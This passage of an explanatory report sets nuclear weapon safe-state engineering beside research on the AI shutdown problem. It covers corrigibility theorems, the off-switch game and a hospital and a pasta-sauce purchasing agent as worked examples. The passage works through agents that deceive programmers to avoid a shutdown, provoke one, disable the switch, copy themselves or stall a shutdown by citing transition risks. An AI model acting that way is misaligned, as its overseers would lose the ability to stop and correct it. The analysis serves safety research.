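| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.99% |

Weapons ten thousand times more dangerous than the limit allows would probably also have had no detonations in these accidents. Showing at the same confidence that weapons meet the one-in-a-million limit would take about three million accidents without a detonation, and the United States had about one accident a year.

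The calculation also makes the record look better than it is by treating all 32 accidents as equally severe tests. In a 1950 bomber crash near Albuquerque, for example, the nuclear material was separate from the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. The official definition of an accident also includes thefts, losses and even "implied" hazards to the public. Some crashes involved several weapons and so provide more evidence, but weapons in the same fire are hardly independent trials.

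There is no accident record for weapons with a weak link. All but one of the 32 accidents happened before mid-1969. The exception was in 1980 at Damascus, Arkansas, where leaking fuel exploded in a missile silo and threw out the warhead, an early-1960s type without a weak link. Routine testing cannot replace that record. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, a report of a talk by the former Sandia director Jill Hruby, describes a programme that tests about 13 weapons of each type a year. That gives 90 per cent confidence of finding, within two years, a defect that affects a tenth of the weapons of a given type.

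The one-in-a-million figure therefore rests on the design argument about materials and the order in which they fail. Contractors had been presenting failure probabilities such as one in a hundred billion, with no data that could support them, so Stevens decided that the case for the new design must not depend on such numbers. That decision seems right, but a design argument can also be wrong. The engineers who trusted melting solder had a design argument too, and the accident record was just as clean then, but laboratory tests showed they were wrong.

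### Plutonium

An inert weapon still contains plutonium and chemical explosive, so perfect weak links in the bombs at Palomares and Thule would not have changed the clean-up. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation from Spain after Palomares, and the clean-up at Thule took four months.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes two other features that reduce this danger. One is an insensitive explosive that is very unlikely to detonate in a fire or a crash. The other is a fire-resistant shell that holds molten plutonium long enough for a crew to put the fire out. But the insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind, and some weapons have no room for it.

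Sandia and Los Alamos ran into the same difficulty when they tried to design a "super-safe" bomb between 1968 and 1970. They wanted a case strong enough to keep the explosive from going off in a crash or fire. By Stevens's account, the bomb would have been several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which the Air Force was unlikely to accept. Stevens also considered the opposite approach, a mechanism that would deliberately detonate the chemical explosive in a severe accident. This would scatter plutonium but rule out a nuclear explosion. A small task group tried to work out how much of that risk the public might tolerate, and concluded that any acceptable limit would constrain the design too severely.

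The more effective remedy was to keep weapons out of accidents. The Air Force cut back its flights with armed bombers after Palomares and ended them after Thule. In the 1970s, the civilian agency responsible for making weapons stopped moving them by air, because a study had found that crashes at take-off and landing were the main source of intolerable conditions. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation that campaigns for disarmament, accepts in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the weapons planned for the 1990s arsenal were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion. The group adds that some risk of plutonium dispersal will always remain, and that fewer weapons and safer deployments are the best ways to reduce it.

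### Waiting for the new parts

A safe state protects only the weapons that have been equipped with it. Before the Goldsboro crash, Sandia had designed a modification that would have improved the bombs' response to such an accident, and the kits existed, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or perhaps even decades later, for checking that safety fixes reached the weapons on time.

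The weak link took much longer to spread. By 1972 it was standard for new designs, but thousands of older weapons remained in service. When Sandia engineers proposed refitting them in February 1974, two of the laboratory's own vice presidents objected. They argued that refitting would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, and that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. That November, Glenn Fowler, a third vice president, still wrote to the government to recommend retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon and replacing four more between 1975 and 1985. Until then, Fowler wrote, the military should keep them on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

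Stevens describes the response as mostly delay through further study. Two senior officials who came to see the burnt hardware reportedly reacted with open anger. In 1979 the Department of Defense endorsed the aim of a safer stockpile but accepted only two of the proposed refits. It asked for more study of ten weapon systems and wanted 17 others left out. Only three refit programmes went ahead, although early retirements and changes in deployment eventually achieved the objectives of six.

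In June 1990 the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, temporarily took the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, off bombers on runway alert. That December, sixteen years after Fowler's letter, he made the ban on loading it in peacetime permanent. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, the report of a panel of physicists for the House Armed Services Committee, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) describe plutonium dispersal, or even a nuclear yield, as the dangers behind such steps. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons still had no modern strong links, partly because their firing systems had no space for the links.

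### Always and never

Most of these delays and compromises come from two demands the Department of Defense makes of every nuclear weapon. The weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and it must never detonate otherwise. Each barrier that might block an accidental signal might also block a real one.

Crews sometimes settled the conflict in favour of "always". The B61-5 bomb was the first with the new safety hardware, but the ageing F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted ground crews to send the signal as late as possible before take-off, but the Air Force had them turn a bypass switch on the bomb's case when they loaded it. The bombs then stood on peacetime alert without one of their two main safety features.

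However, one demand is much stricter than the other. Hruby says in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report that the required reliability is often 0.9 or above. Planners may thus accept up to one failure in ten when they want an explosion, but only a one-in-a-million chance of an unwanted explosion in each accident. They can assign a second weapon to an important target in case the first fails, but nobody can undo an accidental nuclear explosion.

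This imbalance is tolerable because a weapon ordinarily does nothing. It may spend 25 years or more in storage or on alert, deterring an attack by being available. If a fire makes it inert, the owner can replace it with another from a large stockpile, and nobody was relying on that particular weapon to act at the time. But if the agent moving a hospital's appointments stops, that is itself a failure, because the hospital is relying on it to move them.

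### The force has no weak link

Deterrence requires the force as a whole to be able to answer an attack, even one that kills the people authorized to order a response. If every weapon went inert at once, an enemy might see an opportunity to attack. The force also cannot fall back once firing begins. Bombers can turn round, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and US missiles on alert carry no device to destroy them in flight.

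Loss of communication is a harder problem. When a submarine crew loses contact with home, its receiver may be broken or its government may be gone. If the crew's orders are to do nothing in that case, an enemy can disarm the force by destroying its command, but if the orders are to fire, a radio fault can start a nuclear war.

Britain leaves the choice to the prime minister, who on taking office writes a letter by hand to the commander of each missile submarine. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister's options are thought to include ordering the commander to retaliate, to hold fire, to use their own judgement or to join an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so hardly anyone knows what the default has been.

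The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. By most published accounts, leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain authority to launch rockets. The rockets would fly over the surviving missiles and broadcast firing orders to them.

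A government could bring its nuclear force closer to a safe state by storing the warheads away from the missiles, much as crews once kept the nuclear capsule apart from the bomb. An accident or a false alarm could then not launch a nuclear weapon. But putting the warheads back would take hours or days, and planners who expect an attack within minutes have generally refused to accept that delay.

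## What the theory of the shutdown problem assumes about being switched off

The capacitor in a burning weapon melts when it gets hot enough, and the weapon can do nothing to prevent it. An AI agent that plans ahead, however, could try to avoid being switched off. Almost any task goes better if the agent is still running, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that works this out might hide its mistakes from the people who could halt it, or copy itself to another machine. Theorists of the shutdown problem ask how to design an agent that has no reason to do so.

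Researchers have written much less about what a halt leaves behind than about how to make an agent accept one. *Shutdown problem*, from Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many pages on AI alignment, splits the problem in two. Designers must specify what "Suspend yourself safely to disk" means, and they must build an agent that accepts the button that triggers it. Nearly all the formal results concern the second task. Yet as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the usual argument for an off switch assumes that people can interrupt a dangerous activity "without creating an even greater hazard".

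### A button and two goals

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. They want an agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses the button;
2. does not try to prevent the press;
3. does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to;
4. builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise does its normal job as well as it can.

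In the model, the agent takes an action *a*₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then takes a final action *a*₂. The programmers supply two utility functions, or rules for scoring outcomes. *U*ₙ scores the agent's normal work and *U*ₛ scores shutting down. The obvious design applies *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ if somebody does.

This design fails unless the scores for normal work and obedient shutdown balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that normal work scores 10, shutdown scores 4, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent by deceiving the programmers, at the loss of one point from its work score, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it gains by deceiving them. Raising the shutdown score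 to 20 reverses the incentive, and the agent gains by provoking a press, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.

A technique called utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues take from Stuart Armstrong, balances the scores automatically. Whenever someone presses the button, the agent receives *U*ₛ plus a correction:

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*₁]

An agent that shuts down therefore expects the same utility as it would have if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent does shut down when the button is pressed, and that it will not give up any normal work just to change the odds of a press.

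But they also prove that, until the shutdown button is pressed, the agent acts as though it never will be, which can lead to odd behavior. In their example, a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails has an expected value of 10, because the agent counts only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them.

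The technique that makes the agent accept a shutdown also removes any reason to prepare for one, and this consequence matters more for safe states. The agent will accept any loss in how well a shutdown would go, however large, in exchange for any gain in normal work, however small. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a building site and writes the software for its heavy machinery. It would not spend a moment making sure the machines halt safely. By the same theorem, the agent moving a hospital's appointments would make no effort to list the patients whose appointments it had only partly moved for whoever takes over.

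Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have *U*ₛ, the description of a proper shutdown. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is unrealistic, because defining safe shutdown is a hard problem in its own right. An agent confined to one computer could save itself to disk and turn off the power. If an agent were running machinery on a building site, stopping immediately might endanger people nearby. Taking down the half-finished building first would be tidier, but would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

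### Why useful agents take sides

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest how hard it is to design an agent that is neutral about the shutdown button. The theorems cover a wider class of agents than earlier results did.

Thornley's agent has three options. If it chooses Leave, someone will press the button with probability *g*. Prevent lowers the probability to *f*, and Cause raises it to *h*. After a press the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it carries on. Write *P* for the prospect the agent expects after a press and *U* for the prospect it expects without one. Its options are then:

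- Prevent: *fP* + (1 − *f*)*U*
- Leave: *gP* + (1 − *g*)*U*
- Cause: *hP* + (1 − *h*)*U*

Since *f* is the smallest of the three probabilities, Prevent gives the best odds of *U*. According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers *U* to *P* will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers *P* to *U* will reliably choose Cause. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent looks at least one step ahead, prefers better odds of the outcome it prefers, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

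Neutrality between *U* and *P* would avoid both outcomes, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be neutral. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and, between runs of the same length, prefers the one with more facts. Suppose that its preferences are transitive and that, for any two runs, it either prefers one or rates them equal. Then it can rate each short run equal to at most one long run. If a run of either length can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, and the agent can rate the two runs equal in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

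The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would sacrifice to control whether it is shut down. Thornley writes a run as a list of utilities, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means six facts, then two, then a press of the shutdown button. Suppose an agent prefers ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ to ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩. If it has any patience, it will sometimes give up a small amount *e* now to gain a larger amount *ke* later, and so prefer ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, *j*⟩. Together, these preferences mean that it prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩. It would sacrifice *e* to stay on, and a more patient agent would sacrifice more. A similar argument applies to an agent that prefers shutdown.

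In this notation, nothing follows the word "shutdown". One of Thornley's conditions makes the agent indifferent between any two runs that have the same utility at every step and shut down at the same moment. Suppose utility is the number of appointments moved, and in two runs the agent moves six, then two, then halts. In the first run it leaves everything in order, and in the second it leaves forty patients in neither system. Both runs are written ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, so the condition makes the agent indifferent between them.

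Designers could fix this by counting the stranded patients in the agent's utilities. But the agent would then have a good reason to prefer *U* to *P*, and by the First Theorem it would try to prevent the button from being pressed. A harmful off state thus makes the shutdown problem harder, because concern for the people affected gives the agent another reason to stay on.

Thornley suggests dropping the condition that the agent can compare any two runs. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would have no reason to make its run longer or shorter. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this gives up too much. In a simple grid game that lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, agents trained this way choose between the two lengths at random, however many more coins the longer game offers. At the hospital, such an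 agent could not prefer a run that ends with everyone in the new system to one that stops ten minutes earlier with the job half done. It could still prefer the tidier of two runs that stop at the same moment, which might be enough to keep its work in order throughout, provided the designers score the state in which each run ends.

### A state with nothing after it

Thornley is not the only researcher whose analysis stops at shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems about why seeking power is useful for many goals, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that many decision problems of this kind represent shutdown as a "1-cycle", a state that leads only back to itself. This is a sensible way to show that the agent has no further choices. But a state in these models also describes the agent's surroundings, so they stop changing when the agent shuts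 down. The models therefore leave out what happens afterward, such as patients arriving to find that they have no appointment.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) represent shutdown by a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave, and explicitly let the modeller decide which states belong to the set. A modeller might count only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment, or only those in which the agent has created no copies of itself elsewhere. They note that the modeller can also count only harmless shutdowns.

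They then ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a slightly different one. Suppose that every policy whose score is within *ε* of the best possible reaches a safe state in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within *ε*/2 of the best will then reach one in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average. The guarantee does not cover agents that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but that they can leave again. If a change of setting creates such a state, even a tiny change can make the agent unsafe.

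This result is useful to someone who already knows which states are safe. Here a safe state is by definition harmless and stays harmless without control, so it meets two of this report's four tests. Weapons engineers had to establish both properties from the behaviour of real materials.

### When switching off has a price

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reaches a more hopeful result by giving the agent a different goal. The robot tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U*ₐ to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0.

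If the human always chooses correctly, the robot's gain from waiting, over the better of its two alternatives, is

Δ = min{ E[*U*ₐ | *U*ₐ > 0] × Pr(*U*ₐ > 0), E[−*U*ₐ | *U*ₐ < 0] × Pr(*U*ₐ < 0) }

The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision resolves that uncertainty, so leaving the switch working helps a robot that has the same goals as the human.

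Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. That is 6 more than switching off, the better of the other two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of off at zero "without loss of generality", which is mathematically correct because one can always measure the other outcomes relative to off. But a reader may easily take the zero to mean that switching off does no harm. Suppose that it does harm, and is worth −*c*.

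When *c* is 15, acting at once is still worth −2, but switching itself off is worth −15 to the robot's owner. If the robot waits, the human again allows the good action. In the bad case, the human switches the robot off, because −15 is better than −20. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0. The best alternative is to act, at −2, so the gain from waiting is 2.

When *c* is 25, letting the bad action continue loses 20 and stopping it loses 25, so a human who chooses correctly lets it continue. Waiting then has no advantage over acting at once, since both are worth −2.

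| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 15 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | −15 | −25 |
| Propose the action and wait | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Gain from waiting | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The formula gives the same answers if we measure the action's value relative to the off state. With *c* at 15, the action is worth +25 or −5 relative to off, and the smaller term is 0.4 × 5 = 2. With *c* at 25, it is worth +35 or +5, so there is no bad case left for the human to stop. As *c* increases, the gain first rises, to 7.2 when *c* is 2, because the robot's option of switching itself off is getting worse. It then falls by 0.4 for each unit of *c* and reaches zero when *c* is 20.

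So the theorem still holds, but the switch may be useless. At *c* = 25, the button works, the human's judgement is perfect and the robot does not resist, yet pressing the button cannot improve the outcome unless people first make stopping less harmful.

The result is worse if switching off does 25 units of harm but the person at the switch believes it does none. That person stops the bad action, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25 = −4, while acting at once is worth −2. A robot that knows the true harm would serve the human better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a toddler riding alone in a driverless car, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. An operator who cannot see that forty appointments are in transit is also poorly placed to judge when to switch off, though less so than the toddler.

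The hospital's *c* also changes during the night. It is close to zero before the move starts, high in the middle and low again once the move is complete. It depends on the agent's earlier choices too, because moving all the appointments at once makes *c* larger than moving them ward by ward.

### Guarantees that need a harmless halt

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, bring the cost of stopping into their definitions. They write *H* = 0 for a request to shut down and *S* = 0 for the event that the agent, with any agents it has created, has shut down. *U* is the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level, and *U*ₛ₌₀ is what that utility would be if the agent shut down. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

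- **Obedience:** P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If someone requests shutdown, the agent shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** if E[*U*] < E[*U*ₛ₌₀] on the information the human has, then *H* = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever it would be better than continuing. The agent must ensure this, for instance by not withholding information.
- **Caution:** E[*U*ₛ₌₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting down leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

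Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent is beneficial, meaning that E[*U*] ≥ 0. Whenever shutdown would be better, the vigilant human asks for it and the obedient agent complies. Whenever the human does not ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Together these give

E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*ₛ₌₀]

and caution supplies the last step, that the right-hand side is at least zero. Without it, the proof guarantees only that people do no worse than if the agent always shut down. In the game with *c* = 25, the outcome of −2 meets that weaker standard comfortably, because always shutting down would give −25.

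Carey and Everitt added caution because an agent might avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, which would leave even a vigilant human with no reason to ask for it. Caution rules this out, but only on average. Suppose that shutdown is worth +1 at 99 moments out of a hundred and −50 at the other. The average is +0.49, so the agent is cautious, although stopping it at that one moment would be a disaster. Carey and Everitt assume that *U* already allows for any aversion to risk, which would lower this agent's score. Even so, caution is a weaker requirement than being able to reach a safe state from any operating condition.

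Designers also cannot easily check for caution, because it depends on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximize it and would have little need for instructions. They also recognize that switching an agent off directly may be dangerous, for example if it runs an electricity network. They write that shutdown would ideally end the agent's influence on the world and "responsibly return control back to the user".

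Another approach is to make obedience outrank everything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, begin with an agent that scores its work and receives a bonus *γ* for following the human's shutdown instruction. If one task can be worth up to 10, a bonus of 15 is enough to secure obedience, but not if disobeying lets the agent finish three tasks worth 30 in total. No finite bonus is enough for every possible number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make differences in the work's score irrelevant, so the agent could not tell good work from bad.

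The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares options by obedience first and considers the value of the work only to break a tie. It will therefore stop when told, however valuable the work is, and still do good work when nobody tells it to stop.

Benavoli and colleagues require that the value of shutdown not depend on the task, because the command plays the role of an emergency stop. This is hard to reconcile with the hospital example, where a stop at midnight may do no harm but one at ten to eight may disrupt a whole clinic. They rely on people and systems outside the agent to deal with that harm. When an aircraft's autopilot shuts down, a qualified pilot takes over, and where no human operator is available, engineers have ways to bring a system into a fail-safe state. They write that designers "only need to ensure"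 that the surrounding infrastructure can handle the transition. It probably is best to handle the transition outside the agent, since the agent may be what has failed, but "only" understates the work involved. Airlines pay for a trained pilot to be in the cockpit throughout the flight, while few businesses keep spare booking staff on duty all night.

Thorstad adjusts the duty so that the agent must shut down on request in circumstances *C*, because different behaviour may be desirable in others. Thorstad is mainly interested in the case where carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. The harm done by an abrupt halt hardly matters there, since almost any such harm is better than the catastrophe.

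Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's First Theorem covers an agent that someone has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat what it has found in the street, yet prefer to drop it when told to. The request is also evidence. People seldom halt a useful system without a reason, so an agent that respects human preferences should expect worse results from continuing once someone has asked it to stop. This reply is persuasive for agents that already give human wishes considerable weight, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a particular moment belongs to *C*.

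The most radical proposal is to make shutdown the agent's main goal. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues for this, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes. The off button lies just outside the inner sandbox, which is deliberately weak so that any dangerous ability would be enough to escape it. For example, an AI that gained free access to the web could visit a particular page and shut down. A less capable AI cannot reach the button, so it pursues its second goal of being useful.

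In a first sketch, Conitzer writes that there is "no harm done" if the AI shuts itself down. Conitzer is more careful in the rest of the paper, noting that an AI might destroy the world in order to be off, create other AIs to make sure of it, or wait while it arranges favourable conditions. Conitzer therefore wants the AI to shut down "gracefully and quickly", but admits that such words are hard to specify precisely.

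Conitzer also considers the case where an AI fails to reach the button, people come to depend on it, and it later finds a way to shut itself down. People could return to an older model if the damage is not too immediate. But if the AI learned how to shut down from a widely publicized discovery, older models might use it too. Conitzer suggests making the routes to shutdown puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never. That might prevent a late, unexpected shutdown of this kind, but people may depend just as much on an AI that stops for some other reason.

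### Is doing nothing a safe baseline?

Research on side effects, which aims to stop an agent from damaging things that are not covered by its instructions, faces a related problem. Carey and Everitt suggest that methods developed by Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner and their colleagues could help with caution, because they favour actions with small or reversible effects and do not require full knowledge of human values. These methods need a baseline to measure effects against, commonly what would happen if the agent did nothing.

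Measuring side effects against a baseline of doing nothing from now on works well for a cleaning robot next to a vase, since inaction leaves the vase intact. It works badly in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent is partway through its work and forty patients are in neither booking system. A penalty on side effects would push the agent to leave them without appointments, because restoring the appointments would count as a large effect and abandoning the patients would count as none.

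The designers could instead compare the outcome with a world in which the agent never started. Leaving the forty patients stranded would then rightly count as damage. But the longer the agent has been working, the harder it is to estimate what that world would be like, and some of it may no longer be attainable, for instance if the hospital has already cancelled the old system. Benavoli and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by giving "do nothing" whatever value the status quo has, so that it can be a bad option, but someone still has to work out that value.

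In notes on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, defines an abortable plan as one that people can call off partway with little further impact. If an agent built machines that copied themselves, for example, the order to abort would have to reach the copies too. This definition is close to the test of whether a system can reach its safe state from any operating condition, but it applies to the plan rather than the agent.

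The hospital could make the plan abortable by having the agent copy one appointment into the new system, check the copy, and only then delete the original. A halt at any moment would leave at most one patient with two entries, which is untidy but harmless. The move would take longer. Not every task can be divided this way, and a plan may include a stage that can't be aborted once it starts, like the flight of a ballistic missile.

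### Preparing to stop, and deciding when

If an unprepared halt does harm, the natural reply is to tell the agent to prepare. Carey and Everitt describe a method for this, called causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent looks for a policy that does well both if someone asks it to shut down and if nobody does, and it disregards any influence it has over which of these happens. In symbols, it maximizes

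E[*R*ₙ | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*R*ₛ | do(*H* = 0)]

where *R*ₙ rewards normal work, *R*ₛ rewards a good shutdown, and *H* = 1 means that nobody has asked. The agent on the building site would now have a reason to write software that lets the machinery halt, because it gives real weight to the case in which someone asks. If *R*ₛ also rewarded an orderly ending, the hospital agent would keep its list of half-moved patients up to date. This costs some working time but gives the agent no say over when it stops. The difficulty is in writing *R*ₛ, which is the same description of a proper shutdown that Soares and colleagues took as given.

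Tidying up after the shutdown request is riskier, because the agent has to keep running. If the agent also judges when the tidying is finished, it has discretion over when it stops. Soares and colleagues warn that requiring an agent to dispose of dangerous materials before shutting down could have perverse results. They also warn that an agent told to preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs" might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that ability.

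A misbehaving agent can also give the same reasons for delay as an honest one, so researchers who test agents treat such reasons with suspicion. *SurvAIval* (2026) classes deferring or stalling a shutdown as self-preservation, along with handing a delegated decision back to the human. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has a judge mark a model as misaligned if it argues against a shutdown by citing transition risks or the loss of institutional memory. The judge's instructions call this "shutdown resistance dressed up as diligence". A well-behaved model considers the decision on its merits and offers to help with the transition.

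That is a fair standard for most chatbots. At ten to eight in the hospital, however, the transition risk bears on whether to switch the agent off, and an agent that failed to mention it would be a poor assistant. It is probably safest for the agent to report the forty patients and stop, without delaying the shutdown.

People can reduce the agent's discretion by deciding in advance what it may do after a shutdown request and for how long, and by having a separate mechanism cut the power when the time is up. How much time to allow depends on what the agent might do with it. Suppose an abrupt halt does 15 units of damage, five minutes of tidying would prevent all of it, and a misbehaving agent could do 1,000 units of damage in those five minutes. If *q* is the chance that the agent is misbehaving, waiting is better on average only if (1 − *q*) × 15 is greater than *q* × 1,000, so *q* must be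 below about 1.5 per cent.

That level of trust may be reasonable for a planned upgrade. But people often switch an agent off because they think something has gone wrong, which is when *q* is highest. An orderly wind-down depends on the cooperation of the part that may have failed, so it is least reliable in the emergencies where people most want a safe state.

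## What halting an agent leaves behind: system analysis and controlled tests

If nobody can count on an agent to wind itself down, someone has to stop it from outside, and an agent is not one machine with one switch. Take an invented agent that buys supplies for a small company that makes pasta sauce. For the next batch of 10,000 jars it must place five orders: tomatoes, labels, a temporary kitchen crew, jars and lids. The agent consists of:

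- a language model, which reads a record of the task so far and writes the next instruction, such as an order for four tonnes of tomatoes;
- a controlling program, which sends that record to the model, carries out the instruction that comes back, and repeats;
- tools, the software connections through which the program sends email and places orders;
- credentials, the passwords and keys that make suppliers and the bank accept those orders;
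- stored memory, including notes on suppliers and a log of past actions;
- servers, usually one firm's for the program and another firm's for the model.

Copies of the agent may also remain. The company keeps backups of the program and its memory, and the same model serves many other customers at the same time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) describes agents as a planning core joined to memory, tools and links with other agents. If the purchasing agent has passed some of its work to a second agent, that agent has its own program and credentials.

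### Six places to halt it

Perez lists six places where someone could halt such a system and finds that halting it at any one of them leaves something running or unfinished.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What can survive the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The connections to tools | The business using the agent | The program, which may retry, switch to another tool or find another route |
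| The program's server | That business or its cloud operator | The model, and also the program if someone starts it elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with requests to tools already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already changed elsewhere, though perhaps not the logs |

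The sauce company can reach only the tools and the program's server. The model provider can stop the model but may know nothing about the tomatoes. Cutting the power is the most drastic choice and in one respect the worst, because it may corrupt the logs that record what the agent ordered. In a footnote, Perez adds a seventh place for agents that work in groups, which is the channel they use to communicate.

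The order of the halts also matters. If the company stops only the model, the program may still carry out the last instruction it received. The company should probably cut off the tools first, because they turn instructions into purchases, and then stop the program. But none of these halts undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. Perez lists messages sent, orders placed, payments made, and calendar entries and records changed. Some of these changes may be in systems that belong to the business that halted the agent.

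### Three orders out of five

On Monday the agent orders the tomatoes for $4,000, the labels for $600 and the kitchen crew for $1,500. At 3 p.m. the bank questions the series of payments, and a manager shuts down the agent's server. The agent has not yet ordered the jars ($2,500) or the lids ($400). The grower will start picking at noon on Tuesday and deliver on Thursday, and the crew will arrive on Friday.

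At one minute past three, the halted agent seems harmless. The manager could still cancel the tomatoes, or finish the job by ordering jars and lids by hand. If the manager does neither, four tonnes of ripe tomatoes will arrive at a kitchen with no jars. The company will have wasted $6,100, when spending another $2,900 would have saved the batch.

The agent therefore passes the first test of a safe state at the moment of the halt but fails the second, because the situation gets worse if nobody intervenes. As with a reactor, the useful measure is the grace period, which here is the 21 hours until picking starts. That time helps only if somebody knows about the tomatoes.

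On the third test, a halt before the first order or after the fifth would leave nothing to repair. Between those orders, the manager can stop the agent just as quickly, but stopping it does not leave the company in a harmless condition.

The fourth test also gives a split result. The manager did not need the agent's cooperation to shut down its server, but to find out what the agent had ordered, the manager must either read its log or ring every supplier. If the bank was right that the agent was misbehaving, the log is poor evidence.

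### No melting point

Shutting down a server is far less final than melting a weapon's capacitor, because it stops only one running copy of the program. A colleague, an automatic restart routine or an intruder can start another from the backup, with the same memory and credentials.

Physics also doesn't fix the order in which an agent's parts fail, whereas it largely does in a burning weapon. In a cloud outage, the model may fail while the program keeps retrying, or the log may fail while orders continue to go out. The parts that survive are also less predictable than metal. In Mostafavi's formal description, an agent's next action is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on its history and its latest observation, so the same agent restarted from the same log might do something different.

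Among ordinary measures, revoking the credentials comes closest to a weak link, because neither the old program nor a copy can buy anything without them. But someone has to find and revoke every one, and the services that check them must be working. Credentials that expired every few minutes unless somebody renewed them would lapse without a signal. Perez cites two proposals to apply the same idea to processors, which would stop working unless someone, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, periodically renewed their authorization. Such a processor would become inactive through neglect, as a weapon does through heat. This would also stop any other work running on that processor, and it would not stop the delivery of the tomatoes already ordered.

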